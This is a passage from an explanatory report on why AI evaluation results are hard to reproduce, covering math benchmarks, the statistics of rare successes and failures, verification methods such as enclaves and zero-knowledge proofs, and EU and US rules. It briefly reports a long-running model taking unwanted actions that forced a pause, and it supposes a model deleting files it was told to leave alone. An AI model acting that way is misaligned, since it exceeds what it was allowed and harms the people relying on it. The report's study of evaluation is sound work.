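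The best system in both June and October was ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that mainly uses OpenAI's models. According to First Proof (2026), it solved nine of the ten problems in October, two more than in June. OpenAI's latest model on its own solved seven, two more than its predecessor did in June. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives the June scores as "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and four to five for OpenAI's earlier model, because some solutions were borderline.

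A gain of two problems out of ten is only about one standard error, and the October problems may have been easier. Testing the new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the June problems would not settle whether it is better, because the solutions have been online since 10 June and Astra may have seen them. A fairer test would give the October problems to the June model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, without internet access, because that model is older than the problems. This can be done for as long as OpenAI offers the model.

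The organisers could also have run each system several times before releasing the answers. Astra's ten solutions cost only $36. Grading is harder, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described it to Howlett as "kind of a painful, thankless task". But when each system gets a single attempt, a technical fault can change the result. In June a fault left ProofCouncil without a solution to one problem, and a team from Princeton reported that faults had corrupted at least four of its system's calls to the model.

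### Secret questions and dangerous results

FrontierMath includes a small set of unsolved problems and uses software to check proposed solutions. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) says that reproducibility is limited because people have to buy access to this software and because IMProofBench, a set of 39 research-level proof problems, is private.

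Outsiders can't repeat an evaluation on a private benchmark, but secrecy makes repetition easier for the owner. Questions that have never reached a model's training data remain a fair test, so the owner can use them again on the next model. A developer that reports a single run on a private benchmark has chosen not to do more runs.

Ganhotra gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1 percent on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. It disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents, so outsiders can't check either score.

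Some results are secret because they could do harm. Headlines collected in early December 2026 on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news page, mention theoretical flaws that unreleased Claude models found in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Attendees at an invitation-only meeting had discussed Anthropic's results in November. Publishing the details of a usable attack could endanger everyone who relies on the encryption, but Anthropic could still repeat the run, or a few trusted cryptographers could check the results. A government laboratory that tests a model with classified material could also repeat its test or have a few trusted experts check it.

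### Tests tied to a moment

Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench test models on events that have not happened yet. Before the event, a team can ask a model the same question as often as it likes. Afterwards, the test is fair only for older models without web access, because newer models may have learned the outcome in training and any model with web access can look it up.

On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote, visitors type their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Last month's vote can't be repeated because nobody can bring back the same visitors with the same questions. If the site saved the questions and answers, new people can judge them, but that is a rating study, not a live vote.

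Observing a model in use is the hardest kind of evaluation to repeat, because nobody decides in advance what will happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff used a model trained to work on long tasks, it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Nobody can replay those weeks of work, but OpenAI used the failures to design new evaluations, which it can run as often as it likes. It had restored limited access by 22 July (Tarre, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026).

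### What one verified case can prove

How much a missing rerun matters also depends on the claim. One verified solution is enough to show that a model has solved a particular problem, but confirming that a model solves 70 percent of some kind of problem takes many attempts.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is an existence claim. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 AI agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

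The search would be extremely hard to repeat. It ran on an internal model, and an OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. During the search, staff moved agents over from other problems, passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a further-trained version of the model. Even a perfect rerun would now show little, because a new model could have read the published proof.

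None of this matters for the theorem, because OpenAI released the Lean files and anyone with a suitable computer can check the proof without the agents or the model. Anyone can also check related proofs by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge from their Lean files, according to The Next Web.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. That is easiest when the statement is short. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses another OpenAI proof, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for error. Somebody outside OpenAI has already repeated the check.

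The Lean files also can't show who or what found the proof, because they would be identical if a person had written them. The evidence for the claim that AI agents found it in 88 hours is OpenAI's account and whatever records it has kept.

Other kinds of output can be verified in the same way. If a model writes a program that breaks into a test server, a second team can run the program without asking the model to write it again. But checking whether an essay changes people's minds requires testing it on people.

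### From single proofs to a success rate

In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model got results on roughly 9 percent of them. OpenAI considers 63 percent of the 372 fully solved, or about 6 percent of the original 4,000.

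Outsiders can check individual proofs. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs within days. But outsiders can't check the success rate, because the model is not public and OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results.

Even the cost of a success is misleading without the number of failures. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them, though he otherwise found the release fairly transparent (Willison, 2026). If the model had solved one problem in ten at $2,000 per problem attempted, each solution would have cost $20,000 once the failures were counted.

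Studies that report their failures give much more useful success rates. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, or 2.5 percent, with Lean checking the proofs. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, or 9 percent. A simpler agent solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. The nine solutions remain valid even if nobody repeats the search, but the 2.5 percent rate applies only to that agent, budget and list of problems.

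The choice of problems matters as much as the number of attempts. Announcements of famous solutions say little about how a model would do on a typical problem, so Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave them to an OpenAI model, then passed the unsolved ones to a stronger model and finally to a third:

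| Pass | Conjectures attempted | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples | Share with a proposed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 18% |

In total, the models proposed solutions to 125 conjectures, and 84 percent of these passed a review by another copy of the model. No experts checked them, so this is a rate of plausible solutions, not correct ones. Each later model received only the conjectures that the previous one had failed to solve, so the falling percentages don't show that the later models were weaker.

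Evaluators can first show that a model can solve a problem, then measure how often it succeeds. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI then measured how often its models succeeded on the same problem with different amounts of computation, but the disproof did not depend on those results.

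### What a run of failures shows

A second team can fail to reproduce a model's success on a difficult task even when the developer's original result is real. If the model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, each attempt fails with probability 0.98, and the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67. About two out of three teams that each tried 20 times would therefore never see the model succeed.

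If the true success rate is r, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − r)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 14 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, the 20 failures rule out only rates above about 14 percent. In general, n failures and no successes rule out rates above roughly 3 ÷ n.

| True success rate | Chance that 20 runs all fail | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
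|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The second team's failures are strong evidence against a claim that the model usually succeeds, but almost no evidence against a verified success, especially since the team may have used a weaker scaffold or given the model less time. An expensive search may cost too much to repeat until there are enough failures to be informative. If the Navier–Stokes effort had a 2 percent chance of success, 149 repeats at several million dollars each would cost hundreds of millions.

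The developer's own rate may be uncertain too. One success in 50 attempts gives an estimate of 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 11 percent. A second team that gets no successes in 20 attempts has not contradicted the developer's result.

The same arithmetic applies when the rare event is a failure, such as a model deleting files it was told to leave alone. If this happens in 2 percent of runs, a single run will be clean 98 percent of the time. By the same 5 percent standard, one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. It takes 299 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1 percent, and 2,995 to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent.

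Even 3,000 test runs may not be enough for a widely used model. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, those runs would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time, but a million customer tasks would produce about 100 incidents.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. The same answer from a deterministic server 3,000 times counts as one observation. Ten-minute tests can't rule out a failure that appears only after two days, however often the team repeats them. OpenAI said that its long-running model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

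### When a single success misleads

A verified success shows that a result was achieved, but people may misjudge what the model did, for example if humans helped it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that, on the February problems, staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after hearing from experts. Such a proof, if correct, shows what the model and those people could do together, which may be more than the model could do alone. The stricter rules for First Proof's later sets removed this doubt. Some help matters less when testing whether a model is dangerous, since a skilled criminal could give it the same hints.

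Selection is another reason. For some of the February problems, OpenAI presented whichever of a few attempts people judged best. If the final check is perfect, picking the best attempt doesn't weaken an existence claim, but the result doesn't show the success rate. If the check is imperfect, selection can produce false successes. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 5 percent of incorrect proofs, a team that submits 20 incorrect proofs has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Such mistakes happen. OpenAI at first believed that its solution to the second February problem was probably correct, but later concluded that it was wrong.

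Even a correct solution may answer a different question from the one intended. Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. In those cases, the model refuted the conjecture as written, but mathematicians learned little about the problem.

Contamination can also make a success look more original than it was. Three of the four systems solved the second problem in First Proof's June set by adapting a published proof by the mathematician who had contributed the problem. Two of them even reused its labels without citing it. The solutions were correct, but they are evidence that the systems can find and adapt an argument, not that they can invent one.

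OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raises a similar question. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been using OpenAI's products in their own work on related equations. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models. This affects how much credit the agents deserve, but not whether the theorem is true. In a test for dangerous knowledge, the source of a model's answer would hardly matter, because a model that remembers how to make a weapon is as dangerous as one that works it out.

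## What can stand in for a rerun by outsiders?

Anyone can check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof without repeating the search that found it. Evaluation scores rarely come with such conclusive evidence. Outsiders who can't rerun a test need other evidence that the developer tested the model it named, tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, marked the answers correctly and didn't hide unfavourable runs. Each of the substitutes below provides only part of that evidence.

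### Full reporting

The cheapest substitute is a description of the test that is detailed enough for an expert to find fault with. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard from August 2025, sets out what developers should report about benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria under six headings:

- Relevance: the danger the test relates to, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
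- Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods for drawing out the model's best performance.
- Performance: average or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline: how human experts did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
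- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreement about it.

At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one benchmark, since some concern only human graders and others only automatic ones, for example.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025 against 23 criteria. For seven of the criteria, no report gave any of the information. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned its conclusions. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. For their highest-scoring benchmarks, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 5 of 19.

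These scores are a starting point rather than a measure of compliance, because the companies published the reports before STREAM existed. All three scorers helped write the standard, but they let the companies comment on the scores. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

One of their examples shows what a fuller description can reveal. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test that asked for one correct option per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must select every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had named the format it used but had not explained that it might hide a difference between the models.

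Full reporting offers little protection against a false number, because the developer writes the report. It also doesn't directly show whether the test was any good, and STREAM does not grade that. Where details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM recommends that the developer show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reserves in-depth evaluation methods for "trusted networks", so the public might not get the details a critic most needs.

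The August 2025 version of STREAM still appears to be the latest. Other projects cover a wider range of tests than STREAM does. *Evaluation Cards* treats every missing detail as a claim the developer has not made. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared database of about 230,000 results, which should make conflicting scores easier to find.

### Published transcripts

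An outsider who has the raw answers can redo part of the evaluation. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes public records that let a reader open the prompt, the model's full response and its score for each question. Epoch AI also shares the code that ran and scored the test.

Rescoring these responses costs almost nothing and doesn't require access to the model. On GPQA-Diamond, each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so correcting four right answers that the software had misread would raise the score by two points. Reading the responses can also reveal refusals, answers that hit the token limit, and agents that found the solution online.

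A transcript can't prove which model wrote it, though, or that the tester published every run. A dishonest developer could edit the text or leave out runs with poor results. Rescoring a transcript also can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt.

In early 2025, the public copies of Epoch AI's code could also differ slightly from the code it had run, although its internal records linked each result to the exact version. An outsider who got a different total would first have had to rule out the difference in code as the cause.

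Publishing transcripts may also spoil the test for later models, which could be trained on the questions. Epoch AI makes readers solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs that collect training data, but a person who solves it could still copy the questions elsewhere. Transcripts that contain questions about weapons cannot be made public.

### Evaluators inside the developer's systems

A developer that can't publish its test could let an independent evaluator see it. The evaluator would work on the developer's machines or through a restricted connection, inspect the code and the logs of every run, repeat some of the runs, and publish a statement. This could catch nearly everything a public rerun would, including a weak prompt or discarded results. Everyone else would still have to trust the evaluator, which would itself be relying on the developer to show it everything.

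Current arrangements mostly serve purposes other than checking published scores. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes useful voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find new weaknesses in their safeguards.

Evaluators can protect their independence through the terms they accept. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and gives them only summary statistics, so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the company's, and it corrects its errors publicly. Sharing only summary statistics limits reproducibility, however, because the developer can't check SecureBio's marking either.

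Readers also need to know how much an evaluator could see. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, grades audits from limited to very high assurance, and the higher grades require more access, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Common rules for that access are at an early stage. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes some, drawing on input from 39 experts.

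### Joint tests by several governments

Government institutes have tried running the same test side by side. In late 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the international measurement network was then called, published the results:

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 |
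|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the US score even though both teams used the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the rule for extracting answers and the limit on their length. After Singapore corrected its run, the two scores almost matched.

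The UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US's, a difference of about 21 of the 1,319 problems. The UK had apparently used different worked examples, which may be the reason.

The gaps on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, had a different cause. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. None of the teams had made a mistake, but if only one institute had run the test, readers could not have told how much the score depended on the effort put into the prompt.

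Later exercises provide less evidence about reproducibility. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) compared human and automatic graders across languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger project on AI agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore ran the main tests once for each combination of model and language, and the other members graded the transcripts in their own languages. The design therefore could not show whether two institutes would get the same score.

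The verdicts depended heavily on the grader. Human graders and grading models disagreed on 15 to 41 percent of verdicts, depending on the language and the grading model. People also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

For the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU and Australia first ran matching baseline tests to check that their setups agreed. Each then varied different settings, such as the temperature or the agent's tools, so they divided the work instead of repeating it. In one set of 79 tasks, there were 45 that a model solved in some of its ten attempts but not in others. If two institutes had made one attempt each, they could easily have disagreed about many of those 45 tasks without either being wrong.

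A joint test is good at catching faults in one team's code, but it will miss a fault in the materials that all the teams share, such as a wrong answer key. The institutes also need access to the same model, so open-weight models suit these exercises. The practice continues on a small scale. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since jointly tested whether agents leak data during ordinary use.

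### Registering the plan in advance

A team can still run a test many times and report the best result, unless somebody sees all the runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that one leading developer had tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of the best. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the top score would on average have been about two standard errors too high.

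Registration is meant to expose this. Before the test, the team writes down which model it will test, how many runs it will do, which runs it will exclude, how it will calculate the score and what result would change its conclusion. It deposits the plan somewhere that records the date and prevents later edits, so that readers can compare the plan with the report. In the biology trial, for example, registration lets readers see that the disappointing main outcome was the planned one and that the more encouraging pooled analysis came later.

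Registering a plan is a weaker safeguard for a benchmark that may take only an hour, because a developer can run it, look at the score and then register a plan that fits. That would be much harder with an eight-week laboratory trial. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science partly closes this gap in its guide, which calls registration best practice and defines it as approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before evaluators start setting up the model. A developer testing its own model could still have run the benchmark first, unlike an outside evaluator that receives access only after registering.

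Another objection is that elicitation requires trial and error, so nobody can fix the prompt in advance. The guide recommends that evaluators improve the prompt on 70 to 80 percent of the questions, then use the rest only once, for the final score. A team could register the plan between the two stages.

Developers seem to do little of this publicly. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks, but neither company's report explained what combination of results would have changed the verdict. Developers may reasonably want to weigh the evidence as a whole, but Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative set of worrying results beforehand, without a promise to be bound by it.

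### Secure hardware that signs the result

A registered plan and a full transcript could both be genuine and still describe a different model from the one on sale. Secure hardware addresses this. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
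2. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
3. The chip signs the hashes. The developer and the evaluator compare them with the hashes of software they trust, and stop if they don't match.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and scoring code. Neither can read what the other sent.
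5. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
6. Later, a customer can ask for a signature showing that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

The signature would expose a swapped model, altered code or an invented score. But outsiders have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could make the signature unreliable.

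Schnabl and colleagues' enclave had no GPU, so it could only run a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights compressed to four bits each. Running this model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The compressed model also scored lower on MMLU, at 51.4 percent against 58.9, so its signed score does not apply to the uncompressed model.

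GPUs with built-in enclaves have removed most of that slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chips of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a slowdown of about 1.5 percent on four newer B200 chips and 3 percent on eight, for a model with 229 billion weights. Standard software without Asad and Grunseid's adjustments could lose 30 to 40 percent of its speed. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

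*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that H100s don't encrypt the GPU's own memory or the links between GPUs, though the next generation does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards faster enclaves that give up resistance to physical attack, which is a serious weakness if the developer owns the building that houses them.

Trask and colleagues used this approach in 2026 to test Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100. AVERI supplied unpublished safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's institute supplied its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. This was an advance on a 2024 trial, which used only the old public model GPT-2 and five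 rows of public data.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full design. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so outsiders could not inspect all of it, a limit AVERI knowingly accepted. Google's own services also signed and checked the hardware's report. The design depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not conspiring against the user, but here the cloud provider also owned the model, so evaluators had to trust Google more than intended. The pilot shows that two organisations can keep their secrets during a test, but the paper gives no scores for the model, so the public does not yet have a result to rely on. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

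### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check a model's calculation mathematically, without having to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. Software translates the model's calculation into a very long list of equations. The developer runs the model on a test question, records the intermediate values and uses them to compute a proof that they satisfy every equation. Anyone can then check the proof without seeing the weights. The check is quick because it tests the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

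In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combined such proofs for a whole dataset into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score. Like the enclave's signature, the certificate would expose an invented score or a swapped model. The questions are public in their version, so the certificate protects the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's.

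Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing method, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. One proof took 388 seconds to compute and 2.4 seconds to check. At one proof per question, producing proofs for the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond would take about 21 hours, and Llama-2-7B is far smaller and weaker than today's best models. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it checks only a path through the network instead of the whole calculation, and it must reveal the weights along that path.

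Zero-knowledge proofs are becoming feasible for larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates that a proof covering 512 tokens would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Its method is designed to prove how a developer trained a model, not how the model scored, and it estimates some of the times from curves fitted to measurements. Leading models are many times larger and may write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, so nobody is likely to prove their scores this way soon.

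A signature or proof establishes that particular weights, questions and code produced a particular number, but not that the test was a good one. An enclave would have signed Gemma-4's meaningless score of 100 percent, which came from leaving out its unreadable answers. Either could also certify a score that came from a carelessly written prompt, a wrong answer key, or questions the model had seen in training. A developer could also collect 20 valid certificates and show only the best, unless the public log records every run.

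### Matching the substitute to the obstacle

Which substitute is worth the effort depends on why outsiders can't rerun the test.

| Substitute | Obstacle it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full reporting | Cost and human participants: readers can judge the method without paying for a new study | Whether the numbers are true |
| Published transcripts | A withdrawn model or a spent test: outsiders can still rescore the original answers | Which model wrote them, and whether any runs are missing |
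| Independent evaluator inside the developer's systems | Secrecy: one trusted party sees what the public can't | Whether the evaluator is independent and saw everything |
| Joint government test | Cost: institutes share the work and the debugging | Faults in the shared materials |
| Advance registration | Human participants or a spent test: with no second run to expose selective reporting, the plan has to | Runs that took place before registration |
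| Secure hardware | Secrecy, and a test that publication would spend: weights and questions both stay hidden | Whether the test was good, and whether the hardware is secure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Secret weights or a withdrawn model: anyone can check the proof later without the model | Whether the test was good; the proof also adds to the cost |

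## How should policy treat results that nobody outside can reproduce?

Every substitute for a rerun leaves something unchecked, so regulators have to decide how much weight to give a result that only its developer has obtained. Current AI rules offer little help. The EU requires reproducibility without saying how the requirement applies to tests that nobody can repeat, and US guidance on testing is voluntary. The closest precedents come from a long American dispute about air pollution research.

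### What the EU Code demands

Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the full code, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

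Appendix 3.1 of the AI Office's Code requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It states no exemption. Under Measure 1.2, Appendix 3 doesn't apply to the lighter tests that a developer runs at intervals throughout a model's life, but it does apply to the full assessment before a model goes on sale.

Yet Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing in that full assessment, and its examples of suitable methods include red-teaming, uplift studies and stand-ins for tests on classified material. Read literally, the Code requires developers to do a kind of testing that can't fully meet one of the Code's conditions.

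A more sensible reading is that "input data" in the Code's definition of reproducibility can mean the measurements and chat logs that an uplift study has already collected. Another statistician could then reproduce the analysis without recruiting anybody, and another team could resend the messages that made a model fail in red-teaming. The glossary's list of ways to show reproducibility begins with "e.g.", so it allows this reading.

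The glossary's entries on internal and external validity state that the way to demonstrate them will differ between risks and between evaluation methods, but its entry on reproducibility has no such statement. The omission may be an oversight, though a strict official could cite it against the lenient reading. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to keep the application of the Code consistent, and it would be a good place to settle the question.

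The glossary also allows materials to be released securely to the AI Office, so a result can count as reproducible under the Code even if nobody outside the company and that office could repeat it.

### What the AI Office gets to see

Under Measure 7.3, a developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to check it. If a fault affects one transcript in 20, five random transcripts have only a 23 percent chance of including a faulty one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 59 transcripts. The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it probably should for any evaluation used to decide whether a model is safe to sell.

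A bigger weakness is that the AI Office may discover a badly run test after the public already has the model. The developer doesn't have to hand over its report until the model goes on the market, and in some cases it may send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. But the AI Office does get the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce a risk.

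The Commission can also test a model itself. The AI Act allows this when the information from a developer is insufficient or when there is a systemic risk to investigate (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). It allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and any access the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the test, and can appoint independent experts, who have to declare their interests.

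These powers are much stronger than any that outside testers get by invitation. They would let a public body rerun a disputed benchmark on the original weights if it also had the questions and the scaffold. They would help much less with a disputed uplift study, because repeating one requires new participants.

The public might not learn what the Commission found, either. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, objected that the draft contained no duty to publish the outcome of an evaluation, and asked for redacted summaries. The final version's chapter on evaluations contains no such duty either. If the Commission repeats a secret test in secret, the second result is a real gain, but everyone else has to take both results on trust.

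Paskov and colleagues had proposed a more flexible rule, which let developers go without reproducibility if they carefully justified it. The Code kept their definition but left out this exception. They also suggested that a standards body first define the evaluations for which reproducibility improves risk assessment, and then ask for data, code and documentation for those. They thought rigid standards could do harm because evaluation methods change quickly.

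### What US rules ask for

NIST, the US standards agency, is writing guidance for one kind of test at a time. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 whose aims include reproducibility. The draft is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a companion report on the statistics of benchmarks. NIST turned to uplift studies later, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a first draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

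The international measurement network's guide to best practice (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover red-teaming and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents, so official advice is most developed for the tests that are easiest to repeat.

NIST also runs its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that scores models on data their developers haven't seen. Developers can't rerun these tests, but NIST can, and it has no commercial stake in the results.

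In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). CBS News later reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it addresses reproducibility.

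State laws emphasize disclosure more than repeatability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

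New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require published safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

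Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might be able to inspect a result that the public can't, but an auditor checking whether a company follows its own rules doesn't have to repeat any tests.

### Three precedents from US regulatory science

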